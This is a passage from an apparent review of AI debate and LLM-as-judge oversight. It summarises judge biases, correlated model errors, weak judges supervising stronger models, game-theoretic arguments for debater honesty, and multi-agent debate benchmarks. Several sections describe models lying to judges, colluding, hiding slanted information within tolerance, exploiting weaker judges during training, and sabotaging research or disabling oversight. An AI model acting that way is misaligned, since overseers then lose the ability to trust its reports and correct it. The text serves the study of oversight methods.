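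The figures from Yang and colleagues also show how much the order of two answers can affect a judge's choice. When both answers came from other models, LongCat-Flash-Chat must have chosen the same answer in both orders in roughly 87% of comparisons. For Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, the figure was between 1% and 2%, so its choice between two similar answers depended almost entirely on their order. Having the judge read the answers in both orders exposes this fault, but the effect of length is harder to cancel. In the experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. A single accuracy figure can hide such weaknesses. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured seven judges' sensitivity to order, length, style and other conditions separately, and found narrow weaknesses in judges with high overall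 scores.

Judges also become more lenient when they have many rules to apply at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published model specification. In one conversation, a parent asks if melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it had only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it had all 57 rules. In another, the assistant tells a passenger who feels "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from someone drunker. The project page shows that GPT-OSS-120B said this encouraged illegal behaviour when it had a single rule, but called it safe advice when it had the full set.

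Depending on the judge, verdicts on the whole set of rules conflicted with the rule-by-rule verdicts in about 10–30% of conversations when the set had two rules. With all 57 rules, they conflicted in 40–80%. Part of this increase is expected because more checks create more chances for a false alarm. If a judge raised a false alarm on 1% of single-rule checks, 57 checks would produce at least one in 44% of conversations. But Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on each rule, and for 65–79% of the rules the verdicts changed significantly, almost always becoming more lenient. The study had no correct verdicts for comparison, so the judges may be too strict with one rule or too lenient with 57. Either way, a developer who tests a judge one rule at a time won't know how it behaves with the full list. Telling the judge to go through every rule helped three of the six models and made two worse.

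### Why a panel of judges helps less than it should

Using several different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure and warned that models' mistakes are becoming more similar just as people rely more on AI oversight.

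*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4% of its questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people.

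This problem affects debate as well as panels. If the debaters and the judge come from similar models and share a misconception, one debater can state it without the other objecting or the judge noticing. The assumptions of the 2018 theorem rule this case out.

### When last year's model judges this year's

Kim and colleagues also tested using a judge's own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated models more accurate than itself. A flawless model would score no higher than the judge's own accuracy, since it would lose a mark wherever the judge was wrong. The test is pessimistic because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, and here the judge gets no help from reading a good solution.

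Testers can correct statistically for an AI judge's errors by having experts label a small sample, measuring the judge's errors on it and adjusting the judge's other verdicts. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best such correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. AI judges therefore save the least expert work on the newest models, where testers need them most.

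Weak AI judges may still become normal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind described using the previous generation of models as judges to train the next as "a natural way that AGI development could proceed". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most tasks. The older model already exists, and its developer has had time to study its faults. Using a smaller judge also saves money. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, calls to the judge cost more than twice as much as the work it assessed.

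Kenton, Janzer and colleagues built a small version of this arrangement, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that, quickly overtook the judge and peaked between 73% and 75%, depending on the method. At its peak, it led the judge by less than ten percentage points. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on.

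Whether the problem eases over several generations depends on why judges fail. If the gap between judge and model matters more, each new model will exploit its predecessor about as easily as the last one did, but if the judge's own quality matters more, the problem should ease as judges improve. Wang's results tentatively suggest that quality matters more. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training later let fewer wrong answers through, and in two planned comparisons, the model further below its judge exploited it sooner. But Wang had only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations, and the judge was smaller than the model in just one of them.

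An older judge also has to assess kinds of answers that it has never seen. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of future-proofing, meaning whether a judge trained on today's answers will still work on those of later models. Experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that such a judge may lose the advantage it gained from training. Their 32-billion-parameter judge did best after training on answers from the model it would supervise. It produced an average score of 41.1 after training on a weaker model's answers and 40.4 after training on a stronger model's, both slightly worse than the 41.9 it produced with no special training.

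## Why zero-sum rewards were expected to favour honesty

Debate as a safety technique relies on a second debater to keep the first from misleading the judge. Because each debater earns whatever the other loses, "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) predicted that both would do best by telling the truth.

### From opposed rewards to honest answers

Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer and Bob notices. Exposing her raises his reward, and she can't offer him a deal for his silence that benefits them both, because any reward she gains is one he loses. Irving and colleagues pointed out that zero-sum rewards rule out the trading of favours that helps players in many repeated games. Debaters who remembered earlier debates would therefore have no advantage over debaters who treated each one separately.

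Bob is rewarded for exposing an error only if the judge can see it, so the argument depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make every later statement fit the false one, while the opponent needs to find only one place where the story fails. The rules add to this advantage. In competitive debating between people, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered, but in safety debate Alice can win by refuting just one of Bob's arguments, however many he made. Irving and colleagues thought judges might find this rule unnatural. If Alice shows that a weaker argument of Bob's was misleading, the judge may still want to believe his more moving one.

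If lies are that easy to refute, a debater does best to open with the truth and defend it. Both debaters can give the same answer, so neither has to argue for a false one. A debater who doesn't know the answer can also say so, but has to justify not knowing. In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To rebut this, Bob would need to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If the judge accepts such claims too easily, debaters will always claim ignorance and the method becomes useless.

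Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Even if that is right, training may not reach such an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move a third of the time, but two players who keep adjusting to each other's latest habit can cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. Debaters might similarly become honest, forget how to answer lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the next lie that comes up by chance.

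Irving and colleagues therefore also hoped that ordinary training methods would find the honest equilibrium and stay near it. They hoped, too, that debaters at the equilibrium would be about as capable as models trained without safety measures, since developers might otherwise prefer the unsafe models.

### A critic who always attacks

In many later experiments, only one model proposes an answer, and a critic attacks it whether it is true or false. The incentive for honesty can remain even when the critic often argues against the truth, as a simplified model of this setup illustrates.

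Suppose the critic's attack defeats a false answer with probability d and a true one with probability s. The proposer then wins with probability 1 − d by lying and 1 − s by telling the truth, so honesty wins more often exactly when d is greater than s. If d is 0.9 and s is 0.6, the judge is poor, rejecting six out of ten true answers, but the proposer still wins 40% of the time with the truth and only 10% of the time with a lie. Rewards like these push the proposer towards honesty even though the critic is never honest.

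Under the 2018 plan, users receive the trained proposer's answer without a debate, so they wouldn't lose the true answers that the judge rejected in training. But a developer who used the same critic and judge to filter answers for users would throw away most of the good ones. The incentive depends on the difference between d and s, so a test of how often the judge is right doesn't directly measure it.

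The difference can shrink during training. Once the proposer always tells the truth, the critic can win only with spurious attacks, so it learns from its rewards to make better ones, as critics in some later experiments did. If s rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the proposer does as well by lying as by telling the truth.

Lies also differ in how easy they are to defeat. If most lies lose 90% of the time but one kind loses only 30% of the time, the proposer can win 70% of its debates by using that kind. Honesty is the better strategy only if d exceeds s for the hardest lie to defeat that the proposer can find, not just on average.

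### The dispute over zero-sum rewards

Vojta Kovařík argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that the method would probably break under some seemingly harmless changes to the rewards, such as penalizing both debaters when a debate is inconclusive or rewarding both when both propose a good solution. In his example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

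How confusion is scored can determine whether a debater points out a fatal flaw. Suppose a debater who keeps quiet wins half the time, and speaking up raises this to 55% unless it confuses the judge, which happens 10% of the time. Speaking up then gives a 49.5% chance of winning (0.9 × 0.55). If confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, speaking up is worth 54.5% and silence 50%, so the debater speaks up. If confusion means that both debaters lose, speaking up is worth only 49.5%, and the debater does slightly better to keep quiet.

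Kovařík expected nearly any reward scheme that isn't zero-sum to create the same conflict. If the debaters' total reward can vary, they both benefit from keeping it high, and this can outweigh the gain from exposing an error.

Abram Demski reached the opposite conclusion in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He proposed scoring each turn as it happens. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive refutation, and their opponent loses two. There is no penalty for conceding. In his example, one system advises a person who has found $100 to spend it on a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes. Each has gained one point and lost two, so both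 finish on −1.

The extra point of penalty is meant to make conceding better than lying. Suppose a debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and a dishonest reply wins a point at first but is certain to be refuted if the debate continues. With a one-point penalty, the reply is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so a debater who has just lost a point should lie and hope the debate ends there. With a two-point penalty, it is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points, and conceding is better.

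But Demski acknowledged that the game may have other equilibria. If debaters can find a convincing rebuttal to any claim, true or false, each rebuttal earns the debater one point and takes two from the opponent. Both then do better by not rebutting each other's claims, which is what Kovařík feared. Honest debaters also concede quickly under these rules, so a developer couldn't tell from short debates which equilibrium training had reached.

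After a discussion with the researcher Rohin Shah, Demski added a note conceding that "I don't provide much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring". He had wanted that scoring to stop dishonest debaters from arguing forever, but if a liar can always produce another convincing reply, the judge can't distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring. That leaves Kovařík's argument the stronger of the two, although it only shows that shared rewards can create a motive for silence. How often debaters would act on that motive is an empirical question.

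Zero-sum rewards may not be enough to prevent collusion either. A commenter on Kovařík's essay pointed out that training can leave two models with different goals that both happened to coincide with winning. For example, one model might want a finger near a button and the other a current in the wire beneath it. They might then find an outcome that suits them both. Different beliefs can have the same effect. In Kovařík's example, you believe a piece of chocolate is safe and an enemy believes it is poisoned, so you both want you to eat it. He had assumed that the debaters were copies of one model, which removes most such cases, and he thought developers should deal with the rest separately from debate.

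### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In Beth Barnes's experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, one kind of dishonest argument proved very hard to defeat. Irving, who had hired her, described the work in his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Changes to the rules stopped several dishonest tactics, but then a dishonest debater made a long, complicated physics argument with a false conclusion, and neither debater knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater could reply that an opponent who really knew of a flaw would be able to point to it, and a judge who couldn't follow the physics had no good answer to that.

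In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate such obfuscated arguments with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. One debater, Alice, says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but her opponent, Bob, would have to factor the number to know which. He therefore picks a range that is probably free of factors and loses, even though both debaters know that Alice is wrong.

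In this case, the judge could run the quick test. The worrying cases are those where the judge has no such test and the debaters know things from experience that they can't put into an argument. In the illustration's terms, Alice has found a lie with a very low d.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write everything down. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version for uncertain judgements. Alice works through a fixed procedure, parts of which call for human judgement, and at each step she states the probability that the result is a yes. Both debaters then contribute to a random draw that settles the result, so neither can choose it. Bob can stop her at any step and say her probability is wrong. The judge then samples human answers to that step and compares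 their average with her figure. If Bob never objects, her final result stands.

Bob can check each step with a modest amount of work, so Alice can't hide a flaw. If her claim is true, she has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time against any opponent. This guarantee depends on K, a number that limits how far small errors in individual judgements can shift the final result. If K is 1, the proof requires Alice's error at each step to be less than 1/600 and uses millions of samples to settle one dispute. This sample count comes from a proof rather than a practical design, but it doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

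Most of the work falls on the debaters. A model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Recursive debate let the debaters skip nearly all of this by following only the disputed branch.

### Giving the doubter probabilities instead of a choice

Prover–estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps the branching and changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. At the end, a person judges a single small claim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she got the direction right, and loses in proportion to it if she got it wrong.

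Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that they aren't all true together. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities, and not knowing which subclaim is false doesn't help her do that. If all ten subclaims were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

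Bob could abuse this by casting a little doubt on everything. A sound argument in which all ten steps must hold looks weak if each step has only a 90% chance of being true. The protocol therefore raises the stakes at each level, so that an honest prover recovers the reward she loses to such doubts. It also requires stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if a small change in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times as much. ρ is 4 in the earlier example of a two-thirds majority among published papers, and 10 for an argument with ten steps that must all hold.

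Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can answer every subclaim correctly and has at least one stable way to split up the problem. They also proved that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can limit her reward for wrong answers, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. Unstable arguments therefore lose whether they are true or false, which makes the protocol less useful but keeps it safe.

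Both guarantees have practical drawbacks. The estimator's computation grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The rewards that separate honest from dishonest provers are also small. With ρ at 4 and five levels of debate, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/4,096, on a scale where a full win is worth about 1. In principle, developers could tell whether training had worked by checking that her average reward had reached this level, but they would need to measure it very precisely.

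The equilibrium is also of a weaker type, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then adapts to it. The proof constructs the estimator by running a fixed prover repeatedly, so it doesn't cover two models that change at the same time. It also guarantees correct answers only on most questions. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. Researchers have since tried to train models with the protocol.

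### A stronger guarantee and its price

In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive to single sub-claims. The protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy for each question separately, meaning that it is a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob uses the structure of the argument to work out how often to pick each sub-claim, without needing to know which ones are false. At every level, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one.

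With ρ at 4 and five levels, a single debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, while an honest Alice always wins. In the terms of the earlier illustration, s is zero and d may be as low as 0.001, so Alice's expected reward is higher if she is honest, but possibly only slightly. Catching a given lie with 99% probability could take about 4,700 debates. Checking the whole argument would take far more work, since five levels with 99 sub-claims per claim come to about 9.5 billion claims.

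Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box. Further progress would require knowing something about how people reach their judgements, or exploiting the fact that Alice's computing power is also limited.

| Protocol | What honest debaters need | Arguments it can handle | What the proof promises |
|---|---|---|---|
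| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited computing power | Any that end in a checkable step | Optimal play gives the right answer |
| Doubly-efficient (2023) | Enough time to write out the whole argument | Those that people could check step by step | A true claim can win at least two-thirds of the time |
| Prover–estimator (2025) | A prover who can answer every subclaim and an estimator with more computing power | Stable ones | Right answers on most questions, if the estimator adapts to the prover |
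| Li and colleagues (2026) | A prover who can answer every sub-claim | Stable ones | Honesty is best on every question, but one debate may rarely catch a lie |

All four proofs are about whether the verdict is right. Holland and colleagues showed that a debater can get the verdict right and still pursue another aim. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can shift each probability by less than the judge's tolerance without reducing her chance of winning. These small biases can carry information about something the judge never asked about, and the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. For instance, a model that correctly assesses a drug trial could leave the judge with a slanted view of the company behind it. Holland and colleagues proposed checking several steps together for persistent bias, which gives the judge more work and limits only this kind of influence.

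### The conditions in a safety case

Irving co-wrote the 2025 protocol, but he told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "we don't have a good solution to this problem." He also said that the problem isn't specific to debate, because amplification and constitutional AI also rely on models to explain why something is true or false. If a model is good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding the evidence that defeats it, any of these methods can reward a wrong answer. Irving thought they had "a pretty good shot" at running into this problem once models pass the level that people can reliably supervise. The lack of such failures in today's experiments is weak evidence that stronger models will avoid them. Current models, he said, lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours.

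Irving is still not among the most pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In a public debate in August 2026, which gustaf (2026) transcribed in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions could not align superhuman systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what such an argument would need if it were based on debate. Its example is a model that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. In the sketch, a solution to obfuscated arguments is one of several requirements.

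Another requirement is an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that training has tried enough strategies to find the good ones. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour the model produces, so a model that never tries a certain honest objection, by accident or on purpose, will never learn that the objection wins. An equilibrium proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the players have considered every available strategy. The safety case also needs good human input, because debaters can exploit any mistake people keep making.

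Even with all this in place, the model has only learned to be honest on the questions it was trained on. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed continuing debate training while the model is in use, so that the rewards can correct it if it becomes less honest on new kinds of work. Because these corrections come after the dishonest answer, the argument only covers uses where a few bad answers do no great harm. That may include a falsified experiment that others will repeat, but not a single act that disables the company's oversight.

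## Cooperative debate among language models

Cooperative debate needs no training and no access to a model's weights, so anyone who can prompt a chatbot can try it. In the version by Du and colleagues, the final answer is the one that most copies of the model give after the last round of revision.

In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy counted 225 gems, and the other correctly counted 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy corrected its number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. It read the solution again in the next round and changed its answer to 595.

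The original experiments used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly with three copies and two rounds. A single copy solved 67% of the arithmetic problems, a vote among three copies solved 69%, and debate solved 82%. On school mathematics, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85% in the same order. Each test had only 100 problems, so debate's lead over the vote in school mathematics was four problems. Debate also used more computation, since three copies produce three answers for a vote but at least six in a two-round debate.

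Du and colleagues noticed that the copies were rather "agreeable", and suggested that training on human feedback might be the cause. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Sometimes the copies agreed on a wrong answer and confidently called it correct.

### Debates with assigned sides

Some versions give the models different roles. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had one model propose an answer, told a second to disagree, and let a third decide when to stop and which answer to accept. They had found that a model reviewing its own work tends to stick to its first answer. One trick question asks how often a small circle turns while rolling once around a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four rather than the tempting three because, as the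 opposing model pointed out, the trip around the large circle adds a turn. On 200 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26% alone, 29.5% with a vote and 37% with this kind of debate. In a translation test, telling the models to disagree on every point worked less well than a milder instruction.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used discussion among models to grade other models' work. Models with different personas compared two chatbots' answers, discussed them and voted. On 80 questions, GPT-3.5's agreement with human verdicts rose from 53.8% to 60.0% (five more questions), and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8% (two more). When all the models had the same persona, discussion was no better than a single model.

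### What is left to favour the truth

None of these systems rewards a model for exposing another's mistake. ChatEval has no separate judge, and in most of the experiments by Liang and colleagues the judge was the same model as the debaters, so it was no weaker than they were. In the basic method, if only one copy finds the right answer, it gets no reward for defending it and is prompted to reconsider.

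Cooperative debate can still improve accuracy through voting if the copies make independent mistakes, because those mistakes partly cancel. For example, if five copies each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Voting reduces accuracy when the copies are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time.

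Voting can tolerate more mistakes on questions with many possible answers, because wrong answers can split the vote. If no two copies ever made the same mistake, two right answers out of five would be enough to win. The vote would then be right about 66% of the time, even if each copy were right only 40% of the time.

However, copies of one model have the same training and often make the same mistakes. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) used a standard formula to measure the effect. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, then n copies are equivalent to n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent votes. With ρ at 0.5, five copies are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more copies can't raise that above two.

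All of this applies to copies that never read each other's answers. Researchers call a vote among such copies self-consistency, and it is the natural comparison for debate.

### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran that comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for two small open models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
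|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, most of the loss came from arithmetic, where the plain vote scored 99% and the vote after five rounds scored 67%. Discussion scored slightly higher than the plain vote on some tests, including medical exam questions (80.5% against 79.4%).

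Choi and colleagues explained the overall pattern with a model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Each copy has an urn with balls for each possible answer, and an answer's share of the balls is the chance that the copy gives it. The copy adds a matching ball for every answer it reads. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the copy is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own last one, from copies that are also right 60% of the time. On average, it adds three right balls and two wrong ones, so nine of the 15 balls are right, which is still 60%.

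A single debate can still raise or lower the share, to 73% after five right answers or 40% after five wrong ones. These changes balance out over many debates, so each copy's expected accuracy stays the same however long they talk. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. But the final vote can become less accurate, because copies that have read the same answers tend to be right or wrong together, which leaves fewer independent mistakes to cancel out.

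The theorem assumes that copies count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If a copy could recognise a sound argument, it would move towards the truth more readily than away from it, and discussion would help. The theorem can't rule out useful debate, but the copies' average accuracy in the experiments stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem's model predicts. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended this model to include weighing arguments, and trained copies to do so on debates between their own solutions.

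Choi and colleagues also tested a rule that stops a copy from giving up a right answer once it has found one. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Nobody can use this rule in practice, since it requires knowing the right answers. A practical substitute, in which copies keep any answer that matches the majority, improved debate but didn't beat the plain vote on average.

### Comparisons at equal cost

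A debate costs more than its number of answers suggests, because each copy also has to read what the others wrote. Developers measure this cost in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, worked out that a debate among K copies over T rounds, counting the first separate answers as a round, uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

separate answers. Here r is the share of tokens in a single call that belongs to the answer rather than the question. If questions and answers are equally long, five copies debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 35 separate answers.

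Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reanalysed nine studies of multi-agent systems, including debate. The multi-agent system had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it no longer led when compared with several sampled answers. Against sampled or budget-matched alternatives, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and they had a higher average score in only one of the nine studies. In a new experiment on exam questions, debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used the same number of tokens.

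When every copy of a model has the same prompt, discussion can't add new information, though it may help the copies use what they have. Discussion should help more when each model has a different part of the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested this case, and debate beat a vote that used less compute. But debate did worse than a control in which the messages had mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four options.

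Reading messages also takes up space that a model could use to think. Nguyen and colleagues studied models with a fixed limit on the tokens they could read and write for one question. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens, and the question and each message take 200 tokens each. In a debate among eight copies of a model, each copy reads seven messages and has 400 tokens left for its own reasoning, whereas a copy that votes without discussion has 1,800. Across five models and four tasks, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The difference was largest under tight limits and nearly disappeared under a loose one. Nguyen and colleagues noted that Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) had found that debate beat voting when each model had its own token allowance.

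*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of small models, compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote among nine separate answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics and 6.6 on exam questions, but it had no measurable advantage over the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens.

### Right answers abandoned

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied how such debates go wrong, using teams of ten copies of one small model. In the debate condition, the copies read each other's reasoning for two rounds after giving their first answers. In one control, each copy reconsidered its answer alone, and in another, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems. Every condition ended in a vote. The table gives the teams' accuracy on school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers.

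| Model | Debate | Reconsidering alone | Reading about other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |

The differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. Across this test and a second one with science and logic questions, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as reconsidering alone and was not reliably better for any model.

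After reading the others' reasoning, copies of Ministral gave up a right answer 70.0% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 10.7% of the time. Under a formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, these losses and gains balance when accuracy equals the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is about 13% for Ministral. If the rates stayed constant, discussion would lower the accuracy of any team above that level towards it.

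Qwen's copies corrected 18.8% of wrong answers and abandoned only 6.9% of right ones, a balance of 73%. Discussion should therefore have made the average copy more accurate, yet the team did worse than both controls, probably because the copies became too similar for the vote to help much. On average, 83.5% of them agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after reconsidering alone. Anyone who took the higher agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled. On the science and logic questions, Qwen's copies adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time, including cases where that answer was right.

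A model may also change its answer because someone asks it to think again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated this effect from the influence of other copies. They gave 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and focused on 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed. When the copies reconsidered alone, 37% of their answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer when the copies saw the others' choices but not their reasons.

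These 960 switches did little for accuracy. In 349 cases a wrong answer became right, in 295 a right answer became wrong, and in 316 one wrong answer replaced another. When the copies shared their full reasoning, the team's vote was right on 77.35% of all questions, the same as when they reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on 107 others, and used 57% more tokens.

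Hao and colleagues also controlled how many of the four other answers in a group were right. GPT-4o answered correctly 14.0% of the time when one was right, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were.

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they provide little evidence about how today's strongest models would behave in a debate. Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on disputed questions and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

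### Gains from mixed teams

Different models are less likely to share a mistake, so they can correct more of each other's mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested debate on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. The strength of the individual models and the variety in the team mattered most. Changing the order of discussion or letting models see each other's confidence made little difference, and majority pressure still kept models from correcting mistakes.

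In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) combined GPT-4o-mini with two weaker models. Discussion raised the group's accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4% on exam questions and from 86.8% to 90.2% on school mathematics, but GPT-4o-mini alone was more accurate, scoring 82.6% and 93.2%. On common-sense questions, all ten groups in the study did worse after discussion, whether or not they combined different models.

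Some studies report a small average gain even over voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave both methods the same maximum budget and found debate slightly ahead, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Selective debate might be worthwhile if developers could tell in advance which questions would benefit, but those questions were hard to identify in this study.

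### What an opponent or a judge would add

Safety debate forbids models from changing their answers and rewards them for exposing errors. Both rules work against conformity, because a model with a correct but unpopular answer would have an incentive to keep defending it.

A judge could also recover right answers that a vote discards. In Ministral's mathematics debates, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%, so a perfect judge would have raised accuracy by 32 points. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which a judge did better than a vote when debaters failed to agree, but warns that a biased judge can then spoil the result by itself. In the translation debates run by Liang and colleagues, a GPT-4 judge preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's whichever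 side GPT-4 was on, by 136 to 52 in one arrangement and 120 to 77 in the other. This is weak evidence of bias, because GPT-4's translations may have been better.

The judge's ability also mattered in those debates. Human raters gave GPT-3.5's unaided translations an average of 3.42 out of 5. Debate raised this to 3.69 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only to 3.47 with the weaker Vicuna-13B.

Most systems with opposing sides create the opposition with a prompt. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) pairs a "Constructor" that argues for an answer with an "Auditor" described as "incentivized to find flaws". The Auditor is only instructed to find flaws and is not rewarded for finding them.

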